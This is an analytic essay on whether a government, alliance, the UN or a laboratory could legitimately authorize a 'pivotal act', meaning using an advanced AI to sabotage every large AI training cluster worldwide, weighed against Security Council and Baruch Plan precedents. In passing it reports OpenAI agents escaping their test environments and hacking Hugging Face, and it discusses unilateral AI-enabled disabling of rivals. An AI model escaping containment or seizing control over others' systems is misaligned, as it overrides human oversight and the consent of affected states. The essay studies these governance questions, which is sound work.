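In February 2011 Libyans rose against Muammar Qaddafi, who had ruled for four decades. By mid-March his forces were approaching Benghazi, the rebels' main city, and he threatened to show them no mercy. On 17 March the UN Security Council passed Resolution 1973 by 10 votes to none, with Brazil, China, Germany, India and Russia abstaining (UN, 2011). UN News reported that the Council had authorized "all necessary measures" to protect civilians, "while excluding an occupation force" (*Security Council authorizes ‘all necessary measures’ to protect civilians in Libya*).

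The bombing began two days later. It soon stopped the advance on Benghazi but continued for seven months. In April the leaders of the United States, Britain and France wrote that their mandate was not to remove Qaddafi by force, but that NATO had to keep up its operations as long as he was in power. The African Union proposed a ceasefire. Qaddafi said he accepted it, but the rebels refused because it would have left him in office. France dropped weapons to the rebels, and NATO aircraft struck Qaddafi's forces as the rebels advanced. On 20 October an air strike hit the convoy he was fleeing in, and rebels caught and killed him.

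NATO's defenders argue that Libyan civilians could not be safe under Qaddafi, who had threatened to hunt down his opponents, so removing him was a way to protect them. The resolution's wording left room for this argument because it specified a purpose and ruled out only occupation, leaving the choice of other methods to those carrying it out. Still, if the Council had voted in March on a resolution to overthrow Qaddafi, Russia or China would almost certainly have vetoed it.

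The dispute over Libya soon affected the Council's response to Syria, where the government was shooting protesters. A draft resolution in October 2011 condemned the violence but did not authorize force. Nine members voted for it, enough to pass, but Russia and China vetoed it. Russia's ambassador said that the Council could not consider Syria apart from what had happened in Libya. This may have been partly an excuse, since Russia sold arms to Syria and had a naval base there. South Africa's abstention is better evidence that Libya influenced the vote, because South Africa had supported Resolution 1973 and had no such stake in Syria. It complained that governments had abused the Council's recent resolutions.

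Governments that stretch a UN mandate usually need the Security Council's approval again, and the 2011 intervention in Libya made later approvals harder to get. This gives governments some reason for restraint. Whoever carried out a pivotal act would have less reason, because they might never need another vote after ending every rival project.

### Wording, end dates and reports

In the three resolutions that bear on force or disarmament, the Council used broad language and set no fixed end date.

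| Resolution | For, against, abstaining | Main task | When it would end | Who reported to the Council |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 678 (1990) | 12, 2, 1 | Free Kuwait and restore peace "in the area" | No date | The states using force |
| 687 (1991) | 12, 1, 2 | Remove Iraq's banned weapons | When the Council agreed that Iraq had complied | UNSCOM and the IAEA, through the Secretary-General |
| 1973 (2011) | 10, 0, 5 | Protect Libyan civilians | No date | The states using force, and the Secretary-General |

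A mandate's wording matters most when the act takes only hours, because the executor will have finished before anyone can read a report or let the mandate lapse. Suppose the Council authorized a state to "take all necessary measures to prevent the development of superintelligence". Somebody might always try again, so the task would never be complete, and the state could claim permission to destroy chip factories, censor research and watch every computer on Earth indefinitely. A safer text would list the data centres, forbid interference with anything else and specify who decides when the job is done. However, developers could then move their chips to an unlisted site, and the executor would have to ask the Council again.

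Whether a mandate has an end date affects who benefits from the veto. The mandate for Kosovo runs until the Council ends it, so one permanent member can keep it in force by vetoing its termination. In Bosnia the Council authorizes a European force for twelve months at a time, and one permanent member can stop it by vetoing the renewal. If the United States carried out an AI mandate that had to be renewed every ninety days, China could end the American role by voting no.

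An end date can also help a government that has something to hide. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of a UN panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea, after buying North Korean weapons for its war in Ukraine. If an AI inspectorate also needed renewal, a permanent member might close it just as inspectors found that member's secret project. The Council could let permission to use force expire within weeks but have inspections continue until it voted to stop them. In 1993 David Caron, an American lawyer, suggested another solution, a clause in the resolution that would let a majority end it without a veto.

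Reports are useful only if somebody can act on them. Resolution 1973 required states to tell the Secretary-General immediately what they were doing, and required him to report to the Council every month. The countries that had abstained could use this information to complain about NATO's conduct during the bombing, but they could not stop it because the United States, Britain and France would have vetoed any attempt. UNSCOM differed in that the inspectors who judged whether Iraq had complied were supposed to be separate from the forces that would bomb it if it had not. The American spying did so much damage because it blurred that separation.

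### A rule made by fifteen governments

Most Council resolutions deal with a particular crisis, but Resolution 1540, passed unanimously in April 2004, applies to every country indefinitely. A few months earlier, investigators had exposed a network run by the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan, which sold nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The resolution requires all states to pass and enforce laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state groups, and to guard the materials needed to make them. The Council's fifteen members thus created duties that would normally need a treaty, without any other country having to ratify them.

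Several countries objected that the Council had made itself a legislature. India said it would not accept outside rules on matters for its own parliament. Pakistan, which had a seat on the Council that year, argued that a body in which five nuclear powers hold vetoes should not legislate on such weapons, but it voted in favour. The sponsors replied that a treaty would take years and bind only the states that signed it, while a single country with weak laws could supply a terrorist. They also held a public debate before the vote and left each state to write its own legislation.

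This complaint bears on the charge of usurpation. UN members have agreed that the Council may act for them to keep the peace. They can argue that this lets it respond to an invasion or a massacre but not make laws for them, much as a town's police may break up a fight but not write the town's laws. The Council's defenders can reply that the Charter lets it decide what counts as a threat to peace. In 2014 it declared the Ebola outbreak in West Africa to be one, as Security Council Report's *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026) notes. An AI that might kill everyone could presumably qualify too, even though training it is not an armed attack.

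A mandate for a pivotal act would go further than either kind of precedent. It would impose a rule on every country, as Resolution 1540 did, and permit force against those that broke it, as Resolution 678 did against Iraq. The sponsors of Resolution 1540 had assured other governments that it did not authorize force. The Council could fairly claim that UN members had consented to each power separately, but a country that had accepted both might still deny that it had agreed to let fifteen governments use them together.

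Morocco suggested in 2025 that the Council consider something like Resolution 1540 for AI in the hands of terrorists and other non-state actors, according to Security Council Report. Resolution 1540 does not count a body as a non-state actor if it is acting under a state's lawful authority. If the Council copied that definition, the rule would not cover a company with a government licence to build superintelligence, and the leading laboratories could avoid it by getting licences from their own governments.

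### Nine votes and no veto

A Council decision on a substantive matter needs nine of the fifteen votes and fails if any permanent member votes against it. An abstention does not count as a veto. If all five permanent members vote yes, the sponsors need only four of the ten elected members. If China and Russia abstain, as they did on Libya, the sponsors need six. They got seven in 2011, so two more abstentions would have defeated Resolution 1973.

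Nine governments on the Security Council, fewer than one in twenty of the UN's members, can bind all the others, unless one of the five permanent members vetoes the decision. Under the Charter, a country that is party to a dispute must abstain only in votes on peaceful settlement. The United States could therefore veto a proposal to shut down a data centre in Texas by force.

The leading AI projects are in the United States and China, which both have vetoes on the Security Council. Britain and France, two smaller AI powers, also have vetoes. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and Mistral is in Paris. The Council could not have disarmed Iraq if Iraq had held a permanent seat, and most of the AI projects that a mandate would need to stop are in countries that have one.

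The veto has one advantage for legitimacy, which is that the Security Council could not authorize an attack on an American or Chinese laboratory unless that country's government let the resolution pass. This protects the five permanent members from having others impose a pivotal act on them, but India, Japan and Brazil have no such protection. A resolution that shut down their AI projects and exempted those of the permanent members would be lawful, and it would also be the easiest kind to pass. Exempting at least one permanent member might be unavoidable, since whoever carries out the act needs chips to run the AI that disables everyone else's.

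The outsiders also could not easily appeal. The International Court of Justice has never struck down a Chapter VII decision, and it is unclear whether the court has the power to do so. The General Assembly, where every country has a vote and none has a veto, can criticise the Council but cannot overrule it.

### What the Council has said about AI

The Council held its first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, when China said that the technology must not become a "runaway horse", according to ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*. More meetings followed in 2024 and 2025, but by March 2026 the Council had adopted only one text devoted to technology, an October 2024 statement on scientific developments in general. Even that was hard to agree on, and Security Council Report found that members had removed proposals for expert advice and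 for the Secretary-General to cover scientific advances in his reports. They also cut a reference to the need to anticipate the effects of science, which the Council would have to do before giving any mandate for a pivotal act.

The UN Security Council first met specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control, on 23 September 2026 (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026). Two months earlier, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sam Altman of OpenAI told the Council that "labs in San Francisco alone" could not make the most important decisions (Reuters, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, 2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed narrow agreements that every country could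 support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and systems for verifying what models can do (Xinhua, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026).

The permanent members disagreed about almost everything else. France, which chaired the meeting, wanted common rules and a global system for governing AI. Russia wanted each state to decide its own controls (Shang and Tan, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, 2026). Britain promised to seek a single set of global safety standards when it leads the G20 in 2027. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said worries about control were no reason to pause AI or "to constrain it with new global governance structure" (ABC News, *Tech leaders to UN*, 2026). He had said in February that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI (AFP, *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, 2026).

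China is friendlier to the UN but no more likely to approve a pivotal act. At another Council debate on 24 November, its ambassador, Fu Cong, called the UN the main channel for governing technology. He also opposed "using technological advantage to violate the sovereignty of other states", according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026). Disabling another country's chips with a superior AI would fit that description, unless China had voted for it. At the same debate, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to work toward a framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Such a framework could give the Council inspectors it trusted before anyone asked it to authorize force, the reverse of what happened in Iraq.

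## Asking the world for a mandate: the Baruch Plan of 1946 and the routes open in 2026

The UN has once before considered taking a dangerous technology out of national control. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up if other countries let an international body run the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry everywhere. This offer, the Baruch Plan, is the nearest precedent for a country with a decisive lead in AI asking the world for permission to stop everyone else.

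### The American offer

In January 1946 the UN General Assembly set up an Atomic Energy Commission made up of the eleven countries then on the Security Council and Canada. Two months later a group of American experts, led by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, finished the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, a plan for the US State Department. The experts doubted that inspectors could police national nuclear programmes. Making fuel for a power station involves much of the same work as making material for a bomb, so inspectors would have to guess what a plant's owner intended.

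The experts proposed that an international authority own all the uranium and run the dangerous plants itself. If anyone else had such a plant, that alone would prove a violation. The authority would spread its plants among several countries so that no country could take them all if the arrangement collapsed. The report left out punishments because its writers did not want to suggest that they distrusted the Soviet Union, according to OSTI, the US Energy Department's technical information office.

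Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had chosen to present the plan, added the punishments to it. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements," he told the Commission on 14 June, in a speech reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946). He thought a country that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within a year, which left little time for debate.

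The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once the system of control was working. One of the authority's first jobs would be to survey the world's uranium, so the Soviet Union would have to reveal its deposits early. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States could leave partway through having learned a great deal and surrendered very little. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, made the same complaint at the time. He said that the Soviet Union had only two cards, the secrecy of its research and the secrecy of its uranium, and that under the plan it would have to show both before the Americans decided whether to continue.

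### Gromyko's answer and the vote

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, made a counter-proposal five days after Baruch's speech. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each government would punish violators under its own laws, and the Security Council veto would stay. Only the United States had any bombs, and it would have had to destroy them before it had a reliable way to check what the Soviet Union was building. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to accept international controls before the United States gave up its bombs.

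On 30 December 1946 the Commission adopted a report based on Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, described the veto over sanctions as the only major disagreement. Gromyko had accepted that inspectors could make everyday decisions by majority vote, but he said that removing the veto over sanctions contradicted the UN Charter.

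The report still needed the Security Council's approval, and in 1948 the Soviet Union vetoed it. The General Assembly endorsed the plan that autumn by 40 votes to 6, with 4 abstentions, but the endorsement was not binding. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

The ten-to-none vote was a weaker mandate than it looks, because the Soviet Union, the country the plan most urgently needed to stop, did not support it. The ten governments were not very representative either. Britain, France and the Netherlands still ruled large colonial populations that had not elected them. Most of the uranium for the wartime bombs had come from the Belgian Congo. The new authority would have taken control of Congolese ore, but neither Belgium nor the Congolese had a seat on the Commission.

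For countries that joined, the plan would have offered a good answer to the charge of usurpation, because by ratifying the treaty they would have agreed in advance to be punished for breaking it, even if they later objected. The Soviet government was free to refuse the plan and did so.

### Why the plan failed

Zaidi and Dafoe consider the failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each probably enough to produce it. One was that Stalin wanted a bomb and had started a crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway uses cables from Stalin's files to show that Stalin followed the talks closely. In November 1946 Stalin let his foreign minister add a call for international inspection to the Soviet proposals, which the Americans had attacked for lacking it.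 Holloway doubts that this meant Stalin wanted an agreement. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up building his own bomb.

Many American officials did not want an agreement either. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to catch up. It took four years, which two senior science advisers had predicted almost exactly. But Groves controlled the secret information and could tell anyone who disagreed that they did not know the facts. If the US government expected a twenty-year monopoly, it had little reason to give it away. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by mid-1946 the government was negotiating only for propaganda.

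Better diplomats could not easily have solved the problem of inspection. Inspectors who saw enough of the Soviet Union to reassure the Americans would also have seen where American bombers should strike. The Soviet government also suspected that the United States would control any international authority, since it and its allies dominated the UN.

Some of Baruch's critics thought the veto did not deserve so much argument. If a great power broke the treaty, they said, the others would have to decide whether to go to war with it, and no voting rule would make that decision easier. They were right about enforcement, but the veto mattered more for legitimacy, because a Soviet government that had given up its veto by treaty could not have called its punishment a usurpation.

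After the talks stalled, some Americans wanted to impose the plan by force. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed that the United States tell the Soviet Union to accept it or have its nuclear plants destroyed with atomic bombs. This would have been very close to a pivotal act. Its supporters could have cited the votes in the Commission and the General Assembly as their mandate, but those votes were for a treaty that countries could decline to sign, and did not authorize bombing a country for declining.

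The United States did not attack, but mainly for reasons other than respect for the Soviet refusal. Zaidi and Dafoe point to a public tired of war, officials overconfident in their lead, and weak military means. At the end of 1947 the country had only 13 atomic bombs, and its planners did not know where the Soviet nuclear plants were. If an AI could easily find and disable its targets, a government that had sought a mandate and failed to get one would have fewer practical reasons to hold back.

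Zaidi and Dafoe warn against relying too much on one case, and they list several ways AI differs from atomic energy. Private companies are building AI, it is harder to monitor, and it has not destroyed a city, as the atomic bomb had by 1946. Most of these differences would make a world mandate harder to get. But Zaidi and Dafoe thought in 2021 that the great powers had more in common than the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1946. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of such comparisons, finds that researchers mostly treat the Baruch Plan as a warning, though a 2024 paper by Emery-Xu and colleagues revives the idea of an international authority.

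### Five routes and how long they take

A government that wanted permission for a pivotal act today could try five routes. The times below come from earlier cases, few of which resemble a request to shut down AI projects worldwide.

| Route | Votes needed | Past example | Time it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| National law, in the United States | A majority in each chamber, usually 60 of 100 senators to end debate, and the president's signature | Atomic Energy Act, 1946 | Seven months from bill to law |
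| Alliance decision, in NATO | No member objects | Kosovo, 1998–99 | Five months from formal threat to bombing |
| Treaty | Each country ratifies for itself; in the United States, two-thirds of the senators voting | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Four and a half years from first American draft to entry into force |
| Security Council | Nine of fifteen, with no veto | Resolution 678 on Kuwait, 1990 | Four months from invasion to resolution |
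| General Assembly, under "Uniting for Peace" | Two-thirds of the members voting, with no veto | Ukraine, 2022 | Six days from invasion to resolution |

Governments move much faster after an attack. Congress authorized force within a week of the attacks of 11 September 2001, and NATO's members agreed after one day that the attacks probably triggered their promise of mutual defence. But a pivotal act would be useful only before the catastrophe it was meant to prevent, so its supporters should expect governments to move at the slower pace.

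The national route can also hinder the others. Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act while Baruch was still negotiating. The act barred the government from exchanging information on the industrial uses of atomic energy with other countries until Congress was satisfied that international safeguards worked. A later treaty could override the act, but a Soviet reader could reasonably have taken it as a sign that the Americans meant to keep their secrets. The debate over the bill also took up much of the time of the scientists who had been campaigning for international control.

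A treaty's drafters have to decide how many countries must ratify it before it takes effect. The Non-Proliferation Treaty needed 43. It came into force in 1970 without China or France, which already had nuclear weapons and did not join until 1992. The treaty banning all nuclear tests requires ratification by 44 particular countries, including every one with a nuclear arsenal. It opened for signature in 1996 and still has not come into force. A treaty on AI could therefore start soon without some of the countries that matter most, or wait for all of them and perhaps never start.

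The General Assembly route is the least familiar. The Assembly adopted the Uniting for Peace resolution in November 1950, during the Korean War, because the Soviet Union was blocking further action in the Security Council. Under the resolution, if a veto keeps the Council from acting on a threat to peace, the Assembly may take up the matter and recommend what countries should do. Any nine Council members can call an emergency session of the Assembly, and no permanent member can veto the call.

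In 1956, after Britain and France vetoed Council action on their own attack on Egypt, the Assembly called for a ceasefire and sent peacekeepers with Egypt's consent. The closest it has come to recommending force was in February 1951, when it found that China had committed aggression in Korea and asked members to keep helping the UN army already fighting there. In March 2022 it demanded, by 141 votes to 5 with 35 abstentions, that Russia leave Ukraine, but Russia stayed.

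Uniting for Peace would be a poor basis for attacking an AI project. The Assembly can only recommend, so the target would have no duty to accept the attack. The resolution mentions armed force only in response to a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. A company training a dangerous model might threaten the peace but would not yet have breached it, so under the resolution the Assembly could recommend sanctions against the company's country but not bombing. The Assembly could adopt a broader resolution, but many lawyers would deny that this made the bombing legal.

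An Assembly vote would still be worth having, because it is the only one of the five routes that gives Kenya the same vote as the United States. If all 193 members voted, a two-thirds majority would require 129 votes in favor. But the 129 smallest members together have less than a tenth of the world's people, so a resolution could pass even if the governments of most of the world's people opposed it. An executor would have a stronger claim to speak for the world if the two-thirds majority included the most populous countries.

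### Approval before the act

Every route except the last is slow, so an authorizer that waits until the danger is obvious may decide too late. It could instead approve the act years ahead, to be carried out only if a specified event, the trigger, occurs. Resolution 678 had such a trigger, authorizing force if Iraq failed to leave Kuwait by the deadline.

Outsiders should be able to check whether the trigger has happened. "When superintelligence is close" would be a bad trigger, because the executor's own staff might be the only people able to judge it. The Acheson-Lilienthal group had a better idea, which was to count the existence of any unlicensed plant as a violation, whatever its purpose. An equivalent for AI might be a cluster above a stated size whose owner has refused inspection for thirty days.

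Even a good trigger will produce false alarms. Suppose the world has 1,000 large clusters, and two are training something dangerous. A test that catches 95% of the dangerous clusters and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones will flag about two dangerous clusters and ten harmless ones. If the mandate allowed an immediate attack on anything flagged, about five out of six attacks would hit people who had done nothing wrong. The mandate should allow inspection of any flagged cluster, and allow force only if the owner refuses or the inspectors confirm the danger.

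Triggers also go out of date. Baruch said the line between safe and dangerous nuclear work would need constant re-examination, and the Acheson-Lilienthal Report had already shown why. It expressed hope that "denaturing", or mixing in another form of uranium or plutonium, would make reactor fuel very hard to use in bombs. Other scientists criticised the idea within weeks, and it has never worked as hoped.

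The same thing could happen to a limit on computation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* predicts that better algorithms will make models trained at its 10²⁴ limit more capable over time. Someone would have to keep lowering the limit, and would thereby decide which countries the executor could attack. An authorizer that wanted to keep that power could make the whole mandate expire every year or two unless it voted for new numbers.

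### Approval after the act: Liberia

Some governments act first and get approval later. In December 1989 a rebel force under Charles Taylor invaded Liberia, and by the following summer it held most of the country. President Samuel Doe, who controlled little more than part of the capital, asked his neighbours for help. On 7 August 1990 a five-member committee of the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS), a regional bloc that then had 16 members, decided to send troops. About 3,000 soldiers, mostly from Nigeria and Ghana, landed on 24 August.

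The UN Security Council had not authorized the intervention, although the UN Charter requires the Council's approval before a regional body takes enforcement action. Taylor opposed the force and attacked it. Burkina Faso, an ECOWAS member that was backing Taylor, objected that the committee had no power to intervene in a member's internal conflict.

In January 1991 the Council's president praised the West African leaders' efforts. In November 1992, 27 months after the landing, the Council unanimously passed Resolution 788, which commended ECOWAS, condemned the attacks on its troops and banned arms deliveries to Liberia, except those for the ECOWAS force. Some lawyers treat this as approval after the fact. Others reply that the Council can praise a result without having authorized the force that produced it. The exemption supports the first view, because the Council would hardly have let arms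 through to soldiers whose presence it considered illegal. The Council also went further in Resolution 788 than it did for NATO in Kosovo with Resolution 1244, because it praised the intervention as well as accepting its aftermath.

Liberia is a weak precedent for the executor of a pivotal act. The Council could have condemned the intervention instead, and Nigeria would have had to care because it needed other countries' money and trade. The executor of a pivotal act might have no such needs, and the Council might be too afraid to condemn the act.

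Approval after the fact is also very weak evidence that a pivotal act was a reasonable gamble, because only survivors can give it. Suppose that ten laboratories in ten possible worlds each attempt a pivotal act with an AI that has a 50% chance of killing everyone. In about five of those worlds, nobody is left to vote. In the other five, a grateful assembly may well approve of a laboratory that took a terrible risk and won. An executor that counts on later approval therefore has to worry only about the worlds in which it survives.

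In December 1999, West African governments signed a protocol of their own that lists the situations in which they may intervene in a member country, such as the overthrow of an elected government, and lets a council of members decide by a two-thirds vote. Members now gave their consent before an intervention instead of after it. Burkina Faso could no longer say that nobody had given the group the power to intervene in internal conflicts, although it could still dispute whether a particular case fitted the list.

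### Asking gives the plan away

Asking for permission reveals to rivals what the executor intends to do. This hardly mattered in 1946, because the whole world knew about the bomb and nobody could strike American factories. But a country with the first AI able to disable all the others might ask while its data centres were still easy to attack.

Suppose a rival government rates the harm it would suffer from a pivotal act at 100. Attacking the executor's data centres would bring it 30 in harm, through retaliation and lost trade, and would have an even chance of preventing the act. The attack would prevent an expected loss of 50 if the act were certain, and proportionately less if it were not, so it is worthwhile only if the rival thinks the act is more than 60% likely. Before any request, the rival might put the likelihood at 20% and do nothing. A formal request to the Security Council could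 raise that estimate to 80%, above the level at which it would attack. A refusal by the Council would then reassure the rival only if it believed that the executor would obey.

An executor might try to avoid this by asking only a few people. American law lets a president inform just eight leaders of Congress about an exceptionally sensitive covert action. But this approach can work badly. The secrecy of the wartime bomb project excluded many of the people who might have authorized or refused the bomb's use, and still failed to keep the project from a rival. Harry Truman did not learn the details until he became president in April 1945, and most members of Congress learned about the bomb from the news of Hiroshima. Stalin already knew about it from spies in the project, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs.

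Leaving people out also causes political problems. When Secretary of State James Byrnes negotiated with the Soviet Union over atomic energy in late 1945, he excluded several powerful and sceptical members of Congress. They resented it and undermined his proposals.

A government could ask much earlier, before any project is close to being able to carry out the act. It could seek a mandate that specifies what would trigger the act without naming who would carry it out. Such a request would reveal little because there would be no plan yet, and it could reassure rivals if they got a vote on the terms. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* reports a related argument by the philosopher Toby Ord about safety research. He thinks developers should not leave this research until just before they reach powerful AI, because key ideas would leak even with security as tight as the Manhattan Project's,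 and rivals would be close behind.

Governments are less likely to believe in the danger if they are asked early. Baruch could point to two ruined cities, but someone asking in 2026 for standing permission to disable data centres in 2030 has only forecasts and some alarming incidents, and experts disagree a great deal. Governments will find the danger most convincing when asking is most likely to provoke an attack.

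### What governments are considering in December 2026

The US Congress has three serious bills on frontier AI, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

- The FRONTIER Act would be the least strict, with no binding federal safety standards.
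- The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast a company's models improve. Hashim and colleagues think it could in effect ban fully automated AI research. It is still a discussion draft, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

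All of these powers apply to developers subject to American law, and none of the bills would authorize action against a project abroad. Passing them could still help the US make a later request to other countries. Baruch asked the Soviet Union to open itself to inspection while American factories kept making bombs. A US government that had already accepted legal limits on its own laboratories would be in a better position to ask China for the same.

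None of the bills is close to becoming law. The first version of the FRONTIER Act took seven weeks to go from a draft to a formal bill in July, which the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* described as fast. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September but none had reached the House floor. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to ban superintelligence, but *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that senators did not expect his proposal or its rivals to move soon. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its current term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to start again.

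Britain wants an international agreement first. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office says the compact would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. The G20 includes the United States and China, so a compact it adopted would have the backing of the two countries that matter most. But G20 declarations are not legally binding, and nothing Burnham announced would authorize anyone to act against a country that ignored the compact.

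The UN General Assembly created two bodies for AI in August 2025. One is a panel of 40 scientists that reports on AI's capabilities and risks. The other, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is a forum for governments and others, with its first meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Both deal only with non-military matters, and neither can give orders or authorize force. The panel might still eventually be useful to an authorizer, because a finding by scientists from many countries that a certain kind of system was dangerous would be harder to dismiss than one from the executor's own laboratory.

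Campaigners have focused on prohibition. A statement that tens of thousands of people signed in late 2025 called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and "strong public buy-in". The statement requires the public's consent for building superintelligence, but does not specify whose consent anyone would need to enforce the ban, how to measure buy-in, or whether a majority in one country would be enough. It also gives no permission for a pivotal act, since a laboratory that built a superintelligence to stop everyone else from building one would itself be breaking the ban.

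Andrea Miotti, the founder of ControlAI, wants governments to turn such a ban into a treaty. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026), he suggests that members respond to outsiders who keep building with export controls, sanctions or shared intelligence. Members could do most of this with their existing domestic powers. The Trump administration, for example, used export controls to bar foreigners from two of Anthropic's models without a treaty. Miotti does not mention sabotage or military force, so his treaty would need less from outsiders than MIRI's draft, but members would have fewer ways to act against a country that could withstand sanctions.

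Of these proposals, only MIRI's draft would expressly authorize attacks abroad, through Article XII, and no government has adopted it. MIRI acknowledges in the draft that the political will does not yet exist, so Appendix C sets out stages leading gradually from the present situation to the full agreement.

The Baruch Plan shows why the order of such stages would be hard to negotiate. A country's list of its monitored chip sites would also give its rivals a list of targets, as the Soviet Union feared a survey of its uranium would. If China had to produce its list before American companies stopped training larger models, it could repeat Wallace's complaint about the two cards. If the companies had to stop first, the United States could repeat its objection to Gromyko, that it was giving up its lead before it could check what anyone else was doing. The two governments could make each stage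 small and simultaneous, for example by each opening one data centre to the other's inspectors in the same week, so that neither lost much if the other withdrew.

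## Whether anything short of broad global consent answers the charge

Broad global consent means agreement by nearly all states, including those that would lose their AI projects. Nobody planning a pivotal act today could expect to get it. Whoever carried out the act would more likely have permission from a smaller body, such as a government or an alliance, or from nobody. Imagining a single act and changing only who approves it is the simplest way to see how much the authorizer matters.

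### One act and five authorizers

Suppose an American laboratory has an AI that can disable every large AI training cluster in the world for five years. It would do this by sabotaging software, so nobody should get hurt, although the AI might have hidden faults that make it a danger to everyone. The clusters are in 30 countries, but most are in the United States and China.

The laboratory might get approval from its own board, from the US president and Congress, from the nine democracies that would found Forethought's project, from the United States and China by treaty, or from the UN Security Council. The populations in the table are in millions, for 2024, and come from the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024*, which puts the world's population at 8,162 million.

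| Authorizer | People represented (millions) | Share of world | Did the target states agree? | What outsiders could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory's board | 0 | 0% | No | Arrest the directors, seize the company's assets, sue |
| United States | 345 | 4% | One did | Protest, retaliate, ask the General Assembly to condemn it |
| Nine democracies | 345 + 124 + 85 + 69 + 52 + 40 + 27 + 18 + 5 = 765 | 9% | Nine at most | The same, and lobby eight more governments beforehand |
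| United States and China | 345 + 1,419 = 1,764 | 22% | Two did, with most of the clusters | Protest, but hardly retaliate |
| Security Council | 2,045 + 463 = 2,508 | 31% | The permanent members let it pass; most others agreed only by joining the UN | Ask to speak, lobby the elected members |

Of the Council's total, 2,045 million people live in the five permanent members (1,419 million in China, 345 million in the United States, 145 million in Russia, 69 million in Britain and 67 million in France) and 463 million live in the ten elected members.

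The laboratory would have the weakest claim to authorize a pivotal act, but it is also the authorizer that outsiders could most easily restrain. The US government could arrest the laboratory's directors the same day, unless their AI prevented it, while no outsider has comparable power over the United States and China.

The percentages are a poor measure of consent because they include everyone in a country whose government agrees. All 345 million Americans count as saying yes even if Congress approves the act by one vote. The percentages also don't reflect where the clusters are or how much each country would lose.

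The share of the world's population living in the Council's member states can change without affecting anyone's rights. On 1 January 2027, Austria, Kyrgyzstan, Portugal, Trinidad and Tobago and Zimbabwe will replace Denmark, Greece, Pakistan, Panama and Somalia (UN Geneva, 2026; Reuters, 2026). The share will drop from 31% to 28%, mainly because Pakistan is leaving, but the Council will have the same legal powers.

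A resolution can also pass with far less support than that. If China and Russia abstained, as they did on Libya, the United States, Britain and France could pass a resolution in 2027 with the votes of the six smallest elected members. Those nine countries have about 509 million people, or 6% of the world's population, fewer than the nine democracies have.

### What an authorizer can pass on

Locke's point about the royal officer was that nobody can pass on a power they do not hold, so a government could authorize the laboratory's act only within its own country. American approval would cover clusters in the United States, but it would give the laboratory no more authority over clusters in India than if it had asked nobody. Nine democracies could cover nine countries at most, and the board could cover only the machines the laboratory owns.

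Groups often have powers that none of their members has alone, but it does not follow, as a defender might claim, that a large enough coalition has a right over the whole world. A village council may fine a fisherman for catching too many fish, which no single villager may do, but it has this power because the fisherman belongs to the village. Nine villages meeting together could not fine a man who lives in a tenth. Of the five authorizers, only the Security Council has anything like membership to rely on, since nearly every state belongs to the UN.

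Many states are undemocratic and systematically violate their own citizens' rights. Buchanan and Keohane (2006) argue in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* that the consent of such a state cannot make a global institution legitimate, because "there is no legitimacy to transfer". If China's consent does not count, the share that the United States and China represent together falls from 22% to 4%. The Council's 2026 share falls from 31% to about 7% if only the United States, Britain, France, Colombia, Greece, Denmark, Liberia, Panama and Latvia count.

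If China's government cannot speak for 1.4 billion people, its agreement is weak evidence of what they want. But that would not entitle anyone else to act in China without asking, just as a kidnapper's lack of any right to sell his captive's house does not entitle the neighbours to take it. An executor that ignored the government would not be giving the people a say either.

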